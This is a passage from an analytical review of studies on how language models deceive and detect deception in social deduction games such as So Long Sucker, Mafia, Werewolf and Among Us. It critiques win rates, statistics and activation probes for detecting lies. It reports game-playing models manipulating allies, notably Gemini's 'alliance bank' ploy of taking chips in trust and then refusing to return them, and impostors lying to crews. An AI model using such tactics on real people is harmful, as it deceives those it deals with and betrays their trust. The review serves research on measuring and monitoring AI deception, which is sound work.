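Gemini's best-known trick was the "alliance bank". It offered to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping and promised to return them once the board was clear. When it was about to win, it announced that the bank had closed. The developer says Gemini never technically lied. That is true only if Gemini meant to return the chips when it made the promise, and the published messages do not show whether it did.

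The bank may have helped Gemini win, but the evidence is thin. Gemini won 9% of the shortest games and 90% of the longest, which the developer attributes to manipulation building up over time. A later edition of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* lowers the 90% figure to 70% without explaining the change. The four models' win rates in the longest games are 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, which would fit a sample of only ten games. Better play could also explain the result, since longer games give a stronger player more time to exploit other players' mistakes.

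### Sixteen games among copies of Gemini

In the 16 games where every player was a copy of the same model, players never used the phrase "alliance bank", which came up 23 times in the mixed games. The copies talked instead about taking turns, mentioning "rotation" 377 times, compared with 12 in the mixed games. In one message, a Gemini player celebrated that five piles were down and everyone was still friends.

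The absence of a bank from the all-same games is weaker evidence than it seems, because the page gives only the number of mentions, not the number of games in which they occurred. Suppose the 23 mentions came from ten of the 146 mixed games. If each Gemini player proposed a bank at the same rate in the all-same games, 16 games with four Geminis each would produce about four banks, and the chance of seeing none would be only 1%. But if all 23 mentions came from a few long conversations in three games, the chance of seeing none would be about 26%.

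The increase in talk of rotation is much too large to be due to chance, but the 377 mentions are not independent. Once one player proposes a rotation, the others can repeat the word for the rest of the game. Mentions of rotation also don't show that the players took turns fairly. Only one player can win, so a copy could praise the rotation while planning to break it, and a keyword count would record this as cooperation.

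The developer also reports that each copy won about 25% of the games. Four equally good players should each win about a quarter of the time, whether they cooperate or constantly betray each other.

Another count covers phrases the developer calls gaslighting, which means making opponents doubt their own correct observations. Gemini used such phrases 237 times in the mixed games and almost never against its copies. The count includes only four expressions: "look at the board" (89), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). All four can be used honestly. For example, "look at the board" is good advice to a weak opponent that mentions captures that never happened. Copies of Gemini may have misread the board less often and so needed fewer corrections.

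The developer concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects others to and exploits players it finds weak. This would mean that the model deceives its equals less. Duffy and colleagues found something similar with Kimi-K2, which wrote aggressively to weak opponents in Diplomacy but was much more restrained with strong ones. However, aggressive language is different from deception, and a model may be polite to a strong neighbour just to avoid an attack.

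Alternatively, Gemini may have been equally willing to deceive but had no weak player to exploit. A bank needs another player to hand over chips, and other copies of Gemini may never have seemed likely to do so. The private reasoning could help decide between these explanations. Frequent plans to betray the rotation would suggest that Gemini was still willing to deceive, while their absence would favour the developer's reading. But the published total of 107 contradictions combines the 16 all-same games with the others.

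The later edition adds 605 games in which one person played against three models. People won 88% of them, and the phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times. The developer notes that the models may have been eliminated before they could set up the trick, so the low count doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini avoids it against strong opponents. "As promised" and the other flagged phrases remained common.

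The developer also claims that three copies of one model coordinate worse against a person than a mixed team does. The best mixed team held people to a 60% win rate but played only five games. In larger samples, people won 88% of 25 games against three copies of Gemini 3 Flash and 87.6% of 226 games against a team of Gemini, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.

Two more sets of games would help explain why the bank disappeared. In one, three copies of Gemini would play against one weak model. If Gemini offered the bank only to the weak player, its behaviour would depend on finding a suitable victim rather than on a general willingness to cooperate. In the other, Gemini would play against three different models of about its own strength. If the bank disappeared there too, the cause would be the opponents' strength, not that they were copies.

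## Whether copies see through each other better than other models do

Shared weights could help a villager recognise a copy's lie, or help a werewolf tell a lie that its copies will believe. They may also lead several villagers to make the same mistake, in which case extra voters give the village little protection.

A villager can recognise its own model's lies by their style only if that model has a characteristic way of lying. *Triadic Werewolf*, in which one model played every role in a game, offers some evidence that models lie differently. Players labelled their own deceptive statements by type. GPT-4.1 never chose "fabrication", DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it often, and Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards misdirection. Each model's mix of labels stayed much the same across roles. But because the players labelled their own statements, the models may differ more in how they use the labels than in how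 they lie.

### Comparing all-same games with crossed games

If facing its own copies made no difference to a killer, its results would depend only on its own skill and the skill of the group it faced. The averages in a table of results give an estimate of both. In O'Gara's Hoodwinked games, groups banished GPT-4's killers 30.5% of the time on average, and GPT-4's groups banished killers 52.5% of the time. The average over all 16 pairings was 43.2%. So GPT-4's groups should have banished GPT-4's killers in about 30.5 + 52.5 − 43.2 = 39.8% of games. They did so in 26%, which leaves a remainder of −13.8 percentage points. In general,

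remainder = cell − row mean − column mean + grand mean.

This extends the comparison *s* from the first section to more than two models, using percentage points instead of log-odds.

The same calculation works for Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente's four-player game, in which a villager must decide whether to believe the mafioso or the detective. In one set of games, one model played the mafioso and another played both the detective and the villager. Each of five models played both sides, with 100 games per pairing. The remainders in the next table follow from the published win rates but appear in neither paper.

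| Game and measure | Model on both sides | Actual | Expected | Remainder | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoodwinked, killer banished | GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 39% | −7 | Killer |
| | GPT-3 Curie | 56% | 52% | +4 | Group |
| | GPT-3.5 | 43% | 42% | +1 | Group |
| | GPT-4 | 26% | 40% | −14 | Killer |
| Mini-Mafia, mafioso wins | DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 25% | +5 | Mafioso |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 37% | 37% | 0 | Neither |
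| | GPT-5 Mini | 35% | 33% | +2 | Mafioso |
| | Grok 3 Mini | 8% | 13% | −5 | Town |
| | Mistral 7B | 54% | 47% | +7 | Mafioso |

Hoodwinked reports the percentage of killers who were caught, while Mini-Mafia reports the percentage of games the liar won, so a negative remainder favours the liar in Hoodwinked and a positive one favours the liar in Mini-Mafia.

Most of the remainders are small enough to be due to chance. O'Gara played either 50 or 100 games for each pairing, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 points with 50 games and 5 points with 100. A remainder's standard error is slightly smaller, roughly 3 to 5 points. Only GPT-4's −14, about three to four times its standard error, is clearly too large to be noise. Ada's −7 is not unusual, since six of the twelve crossed pairings in Hoodwinked also differ from their expected values by 6 to 8 points.

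Averaged over models, the remainder is −3.9 in Hoodwinked and +1.7 in Mini-Mafia. Both averages favour the liar, but each is less than twice its standard error. Without GPT-4, the Hoodwinked average for the other three models would be +0.9, slightly in the group's favour.

Grok 3 Mini's −5 probably comes from the percentage scale. Its groups lost to only 9% of mafiosi on average, so they had little room to do better. On the log-odds scale, its actual and expected results differ by less than one percentage point. The average for the five models is then a little more clearly in the mafioso's favour, at about 1.6 times its standard error.

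Any reliable advantage that remains for the liar could come from a shared writing style rather than from copies finding each other's lies convincing. In a crossed game of Hoodwinked, the killer writes in a different style from all the innocent players, and the group might suspect it for that alone. A killer that shares the group's model avoids this problem, which could explain GPT-4's result without any special power to persuade its copies. Seating an innocent player from a third model would test this, because the killer would no longer be the only one with an unfamiliar style.

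### Whose copy the villager believes

In Mini-Mafia's crossed games, the villager and the detective are copies of one model and the mafioso is a different model. In all-same games, all three are copies of one model. A villager that favours its own model's speech would therefore believe the detective more readily in crossed games than in all-same games, and the mafioso would seem to do unusually well against its own copies.

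Costa and Vicente also ran crossed games with the other two seating plans, which help to check this. Only the villager came from a different model in one plan, and only the detective did in the other. The next table gives the average remainder for the same five models, this time in the town's win rate.

| Player from a different model in crossed games | Players who share a model | Average remainder for the town |
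|---|---|---|
| Mafioso | Detective and villager | −1.7 |
| Villager | Mafioso and detective | +1.7 |
| Detective | Mafioso and villager | +1.4 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so none differs reliably from zero. The direction of the difference depends on which crossed games are used for comparison. The all-same games should be identical in all three comparisons, but for GPT-5 Mini the town wins 65 of them in two of the published tables and 72 in the third. If 65 were used in all three, the last average would fall to +0.3.

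The middle row is the fairest test of whether a villager sees through its own copies, because a preference for its own model's speech can't favor one speaker over the other. If the villager were better at telling its copies' lies from their true statements, the town would do better in all-same games. The five remainders are +3 for DeepSeek V3.1, +2 for GPT-4.1 Mini, −4 for GPT-5 Mini, +3 for Grok 3 Mini and +4 for Mistral 7B. Four of the five are positive, which fits better detection, but all five are within sampling error.

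Comparing the other two seating plans tests whether villagers prefer their own model's speech. The town won 69.4% of 2,000 games in which only the detective shared the villager's model, and 66.8% of 2,000 in which only the mafioso did. Every model plays each role equally often in both sets, so its average skill in a role cancels out. The gap of about 2.5 points fits a slight preference for a copy's speech, but it is only about 1.9 times its standard error. The gap could also arise without any such preference, because good judges benefit more from a clear detective than poor judges do. If models that judge well also disclose well, seating a model's villager with its own detective would raise the town's win rate.

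### Recognising one's own writing

Research on whether language models recognise and prefer their own writing may help explain why a model might favour a copy's statements. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-recognition as telling one's own outputs from texts by others, and self-preference as favouring one's own outputs. A model can prefer its own text without recognising it, according to the paper. A model playing a villager could therefore find a copy's denial convincing without recognising that the speaker is a copy.

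In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on summaries and found that the models had some ability to recognise their own. Further training made them much better at it, and models that recognised their own summaries more reliably also preferred them more strongly. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, had models write answers to questions and later pick out their own from several. They did not find a general self-preference. The models tended to choose whichever answer seemed best, whoever had written it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the results might differ because the earlier study used a summarising task, short and structured outputs, or fewer models.

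Later results were also mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions recognised its own text across several tasks, while the version without that training did poorly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models rarely said that a text was theirs. When asked which of ten models had written a text, they did about as well as random guessing.

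The newest models do far better on a similar task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models which lab's model had written a short story, news article or opinion piece. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right lab for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other labs, accuracy was at most 35%. For example, the models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's.

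This skill would be hard to use against a werewolf in an all-same game. If every player is a copy of Claude Opus 5.5, recognising Anthropic's style in Boris's speech doesn't help a listener work out his role, because honest players have the same style. The skill would be more useful in a crossed game, where the style identifies the werewolf's side. Opus 5.5 is also very good at recognising OpenAI's and Google's writing, so a strong listener may not need to share the speaker's weights to recognise its style.

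Game speeches are much shorter than the documents that Desai and colleagues used to compare human and AI writing. Those documents averaged 751 words, whereas Mini-Mafia cuts each message off at 200 characters. A villager also hears several messages from each player, and nobody asks it to identify their authors.

Research on how models internally recognise their own messages gives another reason for caution. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 open-weight models mark their own earlier messages in their internal representations, and that no model recognised its messages without this mark. But a villager receives Boris's speech as another player's message, so the mark may be missing even though a copy wrote it.

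*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model may recognise its own output by checking the text against what it had intended to write. A copy playing a villager never formed the intention behind Boris's speech, so it can't make that check. If either account is right, a model could be very good at recognising its own messages but no better than any other model at judging a copy's.

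### Judging which speaker is a werewolf

To use a familiar style to detect a lie, a listener must know how that style changes when the speaker is lying. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, using 150 games of Chinese Werewolf from a competition among 12 models. They compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers and left out players with special roles because those players have different things to say.

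Cui and colleagues found that werewolves used more words expressing certainty, more words expressing uncertainty, and fewer aggressive words, after allowing for each model's usual style and the length of the speech. These differences appear in averages over many models, so different models probably share some signs of being a werewolf, and a listener could learn them without sharing the speaker's weights. However, they did not check whether any statement was true, and the signs may come from knowing who the other werewolves are as much as from lying.

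In another test, five models judged whether single statements came from a werewolf or a villager. Each judge first read a few labelled statements that the speaker's model had made in other games. The judges were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This design could show whether a judge is better at classifying statements by its own model. But Cui and colleagues say they can't identify family effects because each judge came from a different model family. The samples are also small for this purpose. Each judge classified 40 statements from each speaker model, so the standard error for a single judge-speaker pair is about 7.5 percentage points.

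Kao and colleagues and Bauer each used a single outside reader, so their results have the same problem.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 interpret each other's speech in Avalon to test how well they recognised a player's intentions. Applying the remainder formula to the four scores gives a model an advantage of two points out of 100 when it interprets its own copies' speech. GPT-4 scored about 18 points higher than GPT-3.5 on average, so in this test the interpreter's strength mattered much more than whether it was a copy of the speaker.

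### Telling players that they face copies

Players in most hidden-role games don't know that the others share their weights. Two experiments with simpler games examined what happens when players know this.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive ten points apiece and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally. Each contributed point returns only 0.8 points to the player who gave it, but both players gain if both contribute.

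Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or that it was playing itself. In their first two studies, the second statement was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. When told they were playing themselves, the models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if the instructions told both players to put collective welfare first, and 2.0 to 3.3 points more if the instructions told both to maximise their own payoff.

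The effect depended heavily on the wording. In the second study, Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they faced, and no longer asked for reasoning before each choice. With the same two pairs of instructions, every difference was smaller than 0.7 points, and some changed direction.

In the third study, four real copies of one model played together. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when they knew they were playing with copies of themselves, whereas in the first study Sonnet had contributed less. So this knowledge can change how much a model cooperates, but not in a consistent direction.

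*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all work this out and guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and repeating this reasoning without limit leads to 0. A lower guess therefore suggests that a player expects more careful opponents.

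Kim tested 28 models against opponents described as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Among the 21 models that adjusted their guesses in the expected way, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI opponent. The mean was lower against "AI models like you" (3.7) than against other AI models (5.4), but most of the change came from describing the opponents as AIs at all. Kim concludes that these models consider themselves the most rational players, but a model might also guess lower because players who reason alike can expect to reach the same answer. Also, "like you" doesn't necessarily mean an exact copy.

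Neither experiment lets players talk or deceive, so both are weak evidence about who would gain in Werewolf. Both sides would have the information. A villager might ask itself what it would say as the werewolf, and the werewolf might avoid that story because it expects villagers to do this. In So Long Sucker, Gemini talked about cooperation more when playing copies of itself than when playing other models, but the copies were also equally strong players.

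Long and Teplica suggest repeating their comparison in games with conversation, such as *The Traitors*. A simple version would compare games of Werewolf among copies of one model, with and without a line in every prompt stating that all the players are copies. Adding the line only to the werewolves' prompts, or only to the villagers', would show which side benefits from knowing.

### Why more copies may not mean better votes

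Suppose three villagers vote on whether Ana or Boris is the werewolf, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

If all three villagers always vote alike, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one villager alone. Increasing the group to five would raise this to 68.3% if they voted independently, but would not change it if they always agreed.

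Copies can lose the benefit of a majority vote even if they don't vote identically. Suppose each copy judges half of all lies correctly 90% of the time, because they are easy for its model, and the harder half correctly only 30% of the time. Each villager is still right 60% of the time overall. Even if three copies vote independently on any given lie, the majority is right about 97.2% of the time on easy lies and 21.6% on hard ones, which averages 59.4%. Three voters do slightly worse than one because they tend to fail on the same lies. Villagers from different models would do better if each found different lies hard.

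Voting independently isn't always an advantage. If each villager is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of three independent villagers is right 35.2% of the time, while three who always agree are right 40% of the time. A village that is easily misled may therefore lose little by voting as a block.

In a real game, villagers also hear each other before they vote, so a unanimous wrong vote may come from discussion instead of shared weights, as with the false rule that several Clocktower players repeated. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same transcript to three copies of one model and to three different models, and having each vote without hearing the others.

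### A mistake that whole tables shared

*Triadic Werewolf* gives one example of whole tables of copies making the same error. It adds a Jester to a game with two werewolves, a doctor and six villagers. If the others vote the Jester out, it wins and both the village and the werewolves lose. The Jester therefore tries to look suspicious, and everyone else should avoid voting for it. The main experiment had 60 games. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each filled every seat in 20 of them.

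The Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, although their prompt included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester. DeepSeek's werewolves made this mistake in 20% to 30% of games and Llama's in 30% to 40%. A random first vote among the nine survivors would remove the Jester 11% of the time.

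GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 further games in which another villager replaced the Jester, compared with 35% of similar games that included the Jester. They therefore weren't simply poor at finding werewolves. Voting for the most suspicious player worked less well with the Jester in the game because the Jester wanted to look suspicious.

The differences between models suggest that the mistake is more likely to spread among the players when they share a model. A group of GPT-4.1 copies had little chance of including a player who would argue against the vote, while a mixed group might have had one. But all three models made the mistake. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read 54 finished games and guessed the players' roles, it identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from choosing randomly among the four roles. A different model in the group might therefore have missed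 the Jester too.

### A deceiver that learns from games against its copies

In half of the 60 games, the Jester's prompt included lessons from earlier games. The model wrote these after each game, listing what had worked and what to avoid. The other players did not receive them. The table shows how often the Jester won. In the last row, the roles moved between the players' names from game to game, so the models could not rely on a name to identify a role.

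| Model in every seat | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1, roles shuffled | 20 of 32 | 28 of 30 |

With only ten games in each cell, chance could explain the first three changes. The larger GPT-4.1 rerun is much stronger evidence that the lessons helped. In that rerun, the Jester's win rate rose from 62.5% to 93.3%, a gain of about three times its standard error. Most of the extra wins replaced villager wins, since the werewolves had already been losing nearly every game.

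The models wrote different lessons. About 71% of DeepSeek's lessons involved imitating a werewolf, compared with at most about 2% for each of the other two models. GPT-4.1 more often advised erratic or aggressive behaviour, while Llama more often advised subtle hints. Each Jester had learned only from games against its own copies, so it may have adapted to what those copies find suspicious. However, no Jester used its lessons against a different model, so the differences could equally reflect how each model writes advice.

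One way to test this would be to give each list to Jesters at all three models' tables. If DeepSeek's lessons worked much better against DeepSeek than against GPT-4.1 and Llama, the Jester would have learned something specific to its own copies. If they worked equally well against all three, it would have learned a generally good way to play.

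## How deception and detection change with model size

A "larger" model may have more parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It may also come from a newer generation, with different training text and methods, or have had reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem step by step. Each of these could affect lying and lie detection differently, so a comparison is hard to interpret when several change at once.

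*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies but an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. It leaves open whether size, memorised text or newer training methods caused the difference. It also cites Hoodwinked as a case of larger models deceiving smaller ones. But the only models in O'Gara's Hoodwinked games that differed mainly in parameter count were Ada and Curie, both from the GPT-3 family, and Curie, the larger one, was a slightly worse killer. The improvement came with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, newer-generation models whose sizes OpenAI has not published.

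### Why games among copies can hide improvement

When a new model replaces an old one in every seat, the liar and the listeners change together. Costa and Vicente give a formula for Mini-Mafia that shows how these changes can cancel. If *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins, then

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*).

Here logit(*p*) is the log-odds of a mafioso win, *m* is how well the mafioso deceives, *d* is how well the detective discloses its information, and *v* is how strongly the villager's vote responds to the difference between *m* and *d*. If the villager ignores the discussion, *v* is zero and the mafioso wins half the time.

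Suppose the mafioso wins 30% of a model's all-same games. If a larger model improves equally at deceiving and disclosing, *m* − *d* does not change, and the mafioso still wins 30%. If *v* also doubles, the log-odds go from −0.85 to −1.69 and the win rate falls to about 16%. The larger model would then look like a worse liar in all-same games alone, even though it lies better.

Costa and Vicente call *v* detection, but a villager with a higher *v* responds more strongly to what it hears, including good lies. A higher *v* therefore helps the town only while detectives are more convincing than mafiosi. If the mafioso is more convincing and wins 60% of games, doubling *v* raises its win rate to 69%.

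To test the formula, Costa and Vicente repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of their 140 combinations of models and used it to predict the rest. Its squared error was 77% smaller than that of predicting 50% every time. The largest errors came where the formula predicted that the mafioso would usually win.

Published results from games among copies of one model show no simple effect of using better models. In Hoodwinked, the banishment rate rises from Ada to Curie, then falls with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4. In Mini-Mafia, Mistral 7B's mafiosi won about as often as they would if the villager guessed at random. The other four models' mafiosi won less often, and Grok 3 Mini's won only 8 of 100 games.

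Grok 3 Mini's mafiosi did poorly when every player was Grok 3 Mini because its villagers are unusually good at detecting deception, not because it lies badly. Averaged over the five models that Costa and Vicente used as opponents, its mafiosi won 35% of games, compared with 27% for Mistral 7B's.

### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso measured deception and detection separately by giving each model one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. They had 18 models popular in April 2025 play 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us, each with two impostors and five crewmates. They assigned models to seats at random, so different models played together. The prompts explained the rules but gave no examples of deceptive play.

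Every model starts with 1,500 points in each role. After a game, an impostor's rating *R* changes according to

*R*new = *R*old + 32 × (*S* − *E*),

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the probability of winning that its rating implies against the crewmates' average rating. An impostor with 1,600 points facing a crew that averages 1,500 has an *E* of 64%. It gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it doesn't. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define the detection rating for crewmates similarly.

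Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models. But smaller models and models without reasoning training did about as well as the most advanced ones when playing as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection. Agarwal and colleagues proposed much the same hypothesis in *WOLF*.

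In the post that introduced *Among Us*, the researchers attributed the pattern to frontier models, the most advanced ones available. In the later paper, they attribute it to models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks. The two groups overlap because this reasoning training was new in 2025 and developers applied it mainly to their latest models. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of a newer model generation.

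In a second experiment, Llama 3.3 70B played 400 games with Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters. Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say this fits a trend of larger models being relatively more deceptive. But different companies trained the two models on different data, so size is again only one possible reason for the result.

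Bauer's Secret Hitler games compare models with and without reasoning training more cleanly. R1 Distill 70B is Llama 3.3 70B with further training on answers written by a reasoning model, so both have the same number of parameters. R1 Distill won more often than Llama in both deceptive roles, although a judge reading the chat identified it more easily. Bauer did not measure how well either model detected lies, so the comparison tests only the part of the claim about deception.

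### Whether the ratings exaggerate the gap

The rating method could produce the same pattern even if models improved equally at deceiving and detecting, because an impostor is one of two players on its side and a crewmate is one of five. Suppose each side plays at the average level of its members, and a model is 100 points better than average in both roles. With average teammates, it would raise its side's level by 50 points as an impostor but only 20 as a crewmate.

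The model's ratings would settle at about 50 points above average for deception and 20 for detection, so it would seem better at deceiving than at detecting. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compare the two ratings directly, without adjusting for the number of teammates. A single crewmate may sometimes matter more than in this calculation, for example when it is the only witness to a murder.

Crossed games avoid the problem because one model plays the whole side, and they don't show deception improving faster than detection. In Hoodwinked, the newer models were better in both roles by similar margins. On Clocktower Radio, the gap between the strongest and weakest entries is larger when they play on the good team than on the evil team, though playing good there also takes logical deduction.

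The detection rating has another weakness, because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, as they nearly always did in the Minecraft version by Ahn and colleagues. If most crew wins in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games came from tasks, a model could get much better at spotting lies without gaining many points. A fairer measure would compare how often each crewmate voted for an impostor with how often a random vote would have done so.

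### Detecting deception inside the model

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether deception can be detected from a model's activations, which the other players never see. Activations are long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take these numbers as input, to distinguish Phi-4's honest output from its dishonest output. They then applied the probes to games of Among Us.

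Probes trained on examples in which a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest reached an AUROC above 95%, meaning they scored a randomly chosen deceptive output higher than a randomly chosen honest one more than 95% of the time. The listeners in *WOLF*, who had only the speakers' words, did little better than guessing on a similar measure. The experiments used different models and different labels for deception, but the large gap suggests that a model's activations contain much more evidence of deception than its speech does.

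A probe might succeed by detecting the impostor's role instead of the lie. In these games, the deception label correlates closely with being an impostor, and the prompt states each player's role. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of Among Us statements that can separate role from lying. It includes impostor statements that contain nothing false, as well as 1,616 false statements by crewmates. Because crewmates rarely lie, the researchers produced these false statements by replaying each situation and instructing the same model to assert a particular falsehood. A probe that detects only the role would score these lying crewmates as honest.

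The probes show what an outside monitor with access to the weights might detect. They do not show whether listeners get better at detecting lies as fast as speakers get better at lying as models get larger, because a villager cannot read a speaker's activations, even when the speaker is a copy of the same model.

### Small and large models from the same family

*Among Them* (Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying size alone. It compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models in each pair come from roughly the same generation, and none of the eight is a reasoning model. However, only the Llama sizes are public, and a developer may train its small and large models differently.

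The games used another text version of Among Us, with one impostor and four crewmates. Each of the eight models played the impostor in ten games against four copies of every model, including itself. This produced 560 games between different models and 80 among copies of one model. Impostors won 39% of the 640 games.

Larger models showed no advantage. The difference in wins between small and large models had a p-value of 0.991, meaning that chance alone would almost always produce a difference at least as big. Of the 640 games, 320 set a small model against a large one. That is probably enough to detect an advantage if larger models win 58% of such games, but a 53% win rate could easily go undetected.

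The test seems to combine wins in both roles, so larger models could be better liars and worse detectors and still win as often overall as smaller ones. GPT-4o partly fits that pattern, since it won the fewest games of any model, mainly because its crews lost so often. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, also a large model, had the highest win rate as crewmates, at 80%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, had the highest as impostor, at 51%. The results for individual models therefore give little support to the idea that size favours deception.

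The rules may help explain why the two studies of Among Us disagree. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version, the impostors win if time runs out, so they benefit from surviving quietly. In Idziejczak and colleagues' version, the crew wins if the game reaches its limit of 40 rounds. As an impostor, GPT-4o pretended to do tasks in 76% of its rounds, compared with 28% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its games often reached the limit. Its impostors would have won those games under the other rule. A low win rate for GPT-4o's impostors is therefore poor evidence that its crewmates detected the deception.

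Larger models could also make obvious mistakes. Impostors admitted their role, or admitted faking a task, in 31 games, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 23 of them. One impostor began its public message by announcing that, as the impostor, it would now write a helpful-sounding reply. The crews noticed the admission in only 8 of the 31 games, although doing so required no skill at lie detection. Civilians in *MIRAGE* similarly failed to vote for a killer who had confessed.

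Idziejczak and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash label 25 persuasion techniques in the players' speech, such as appeals to logic or shifting the burden of proof. Small and large models used almost the same number of techniques. Players who used more of them won less often, with a correlation of −0.24. Suspicion could explain this correlation without persuasion backfiring, since a player under suspicion has to defend itself more and is also more likely to lose.

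### Lying, judging and disclosing in Mini-Mafia

Costa and Vicente tested ten models in every role, which allows a more detailed comparison. They made the other two players copies of a single model and ran the games with five different choices of that model. The table averages the published counts over all five, so each percentage comes from 500 games and has a standard error of about two percentage points. The last three models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The developers of most of the others have not published sizes.

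| Model | Mafia wins with it as mafioso | Town wins with it as villager | Town wins with it as detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |
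| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |

On average, the seven other models did better than the three small ones by 11 points as the mafioso, 9 as the villager and 29 as the detective. So the largest gap is in persuading the villager of something true, rather than in deceiving or detecting. Part of that gap comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where in 70% of games the detective never revealed its role, but the gap is still 20 points without Llama.

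In all-same games, if stronger models gain more in disclosure than in deception, *m* − *d* falls and the mafioso wins less often, even though it lies better. That would help explain why Mistral 7B's mafiosi did better against their own copies than any stronger model's mafiosi did.

Costa and Vicente emphasise that lightweight models often did better than flagship ones. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager by a wide margin, while Claude Sonnet 4 did no better as a villager than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is strong evidence against a simple rule that larger models are better judges, but it does not show that being small helps, because the three models known to be small were all weak judges.

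The difference between Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 may be partly due to reasoning. Players had to begin their vote with a name and could explain it only afterwards, so a model that doesn't reason privately chooses a name before weighing the evidence. Grok 3 Mini reasons before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4 does so at length only when the user turns that option on, and the published settings don't include it. If this explanation is right, reasoning training improves detection, contrary to what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found. Running Claude Sonnet 4 with and without private reasoning would test the explanation.

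Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.1 played the villager well under the same published settings. Opus is the larger model in Anthropic's range, so comparing it with Sonnet also gives a rough measure of the effect of size within one family. Opus was clearly better at detecting lies, with a win rate 18 points higher than Sonnet's as the villager. It was no better at lying, since its win rate as the mafioso was only about one or two points higher. The difference was similarly small for the detective.

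GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini are smaller OpenAI models from different generations. GPT-5 Mini did six points better as the detective, about twice the standard error of the difference, and about the same in the other two roles. Costa and Vicente say they set GPT-5 Mini to minimal reasoning effort, so this comparison leaves out most of what reasoning training might have added.

All these rankings depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced their roughly 800-word prompt with a 12-word one, the new mafioso scores correlated with the originals at only about 0.5. A small difference between two models could therefore disappear or reverse with different instructions.

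### Werewolf leaderboards

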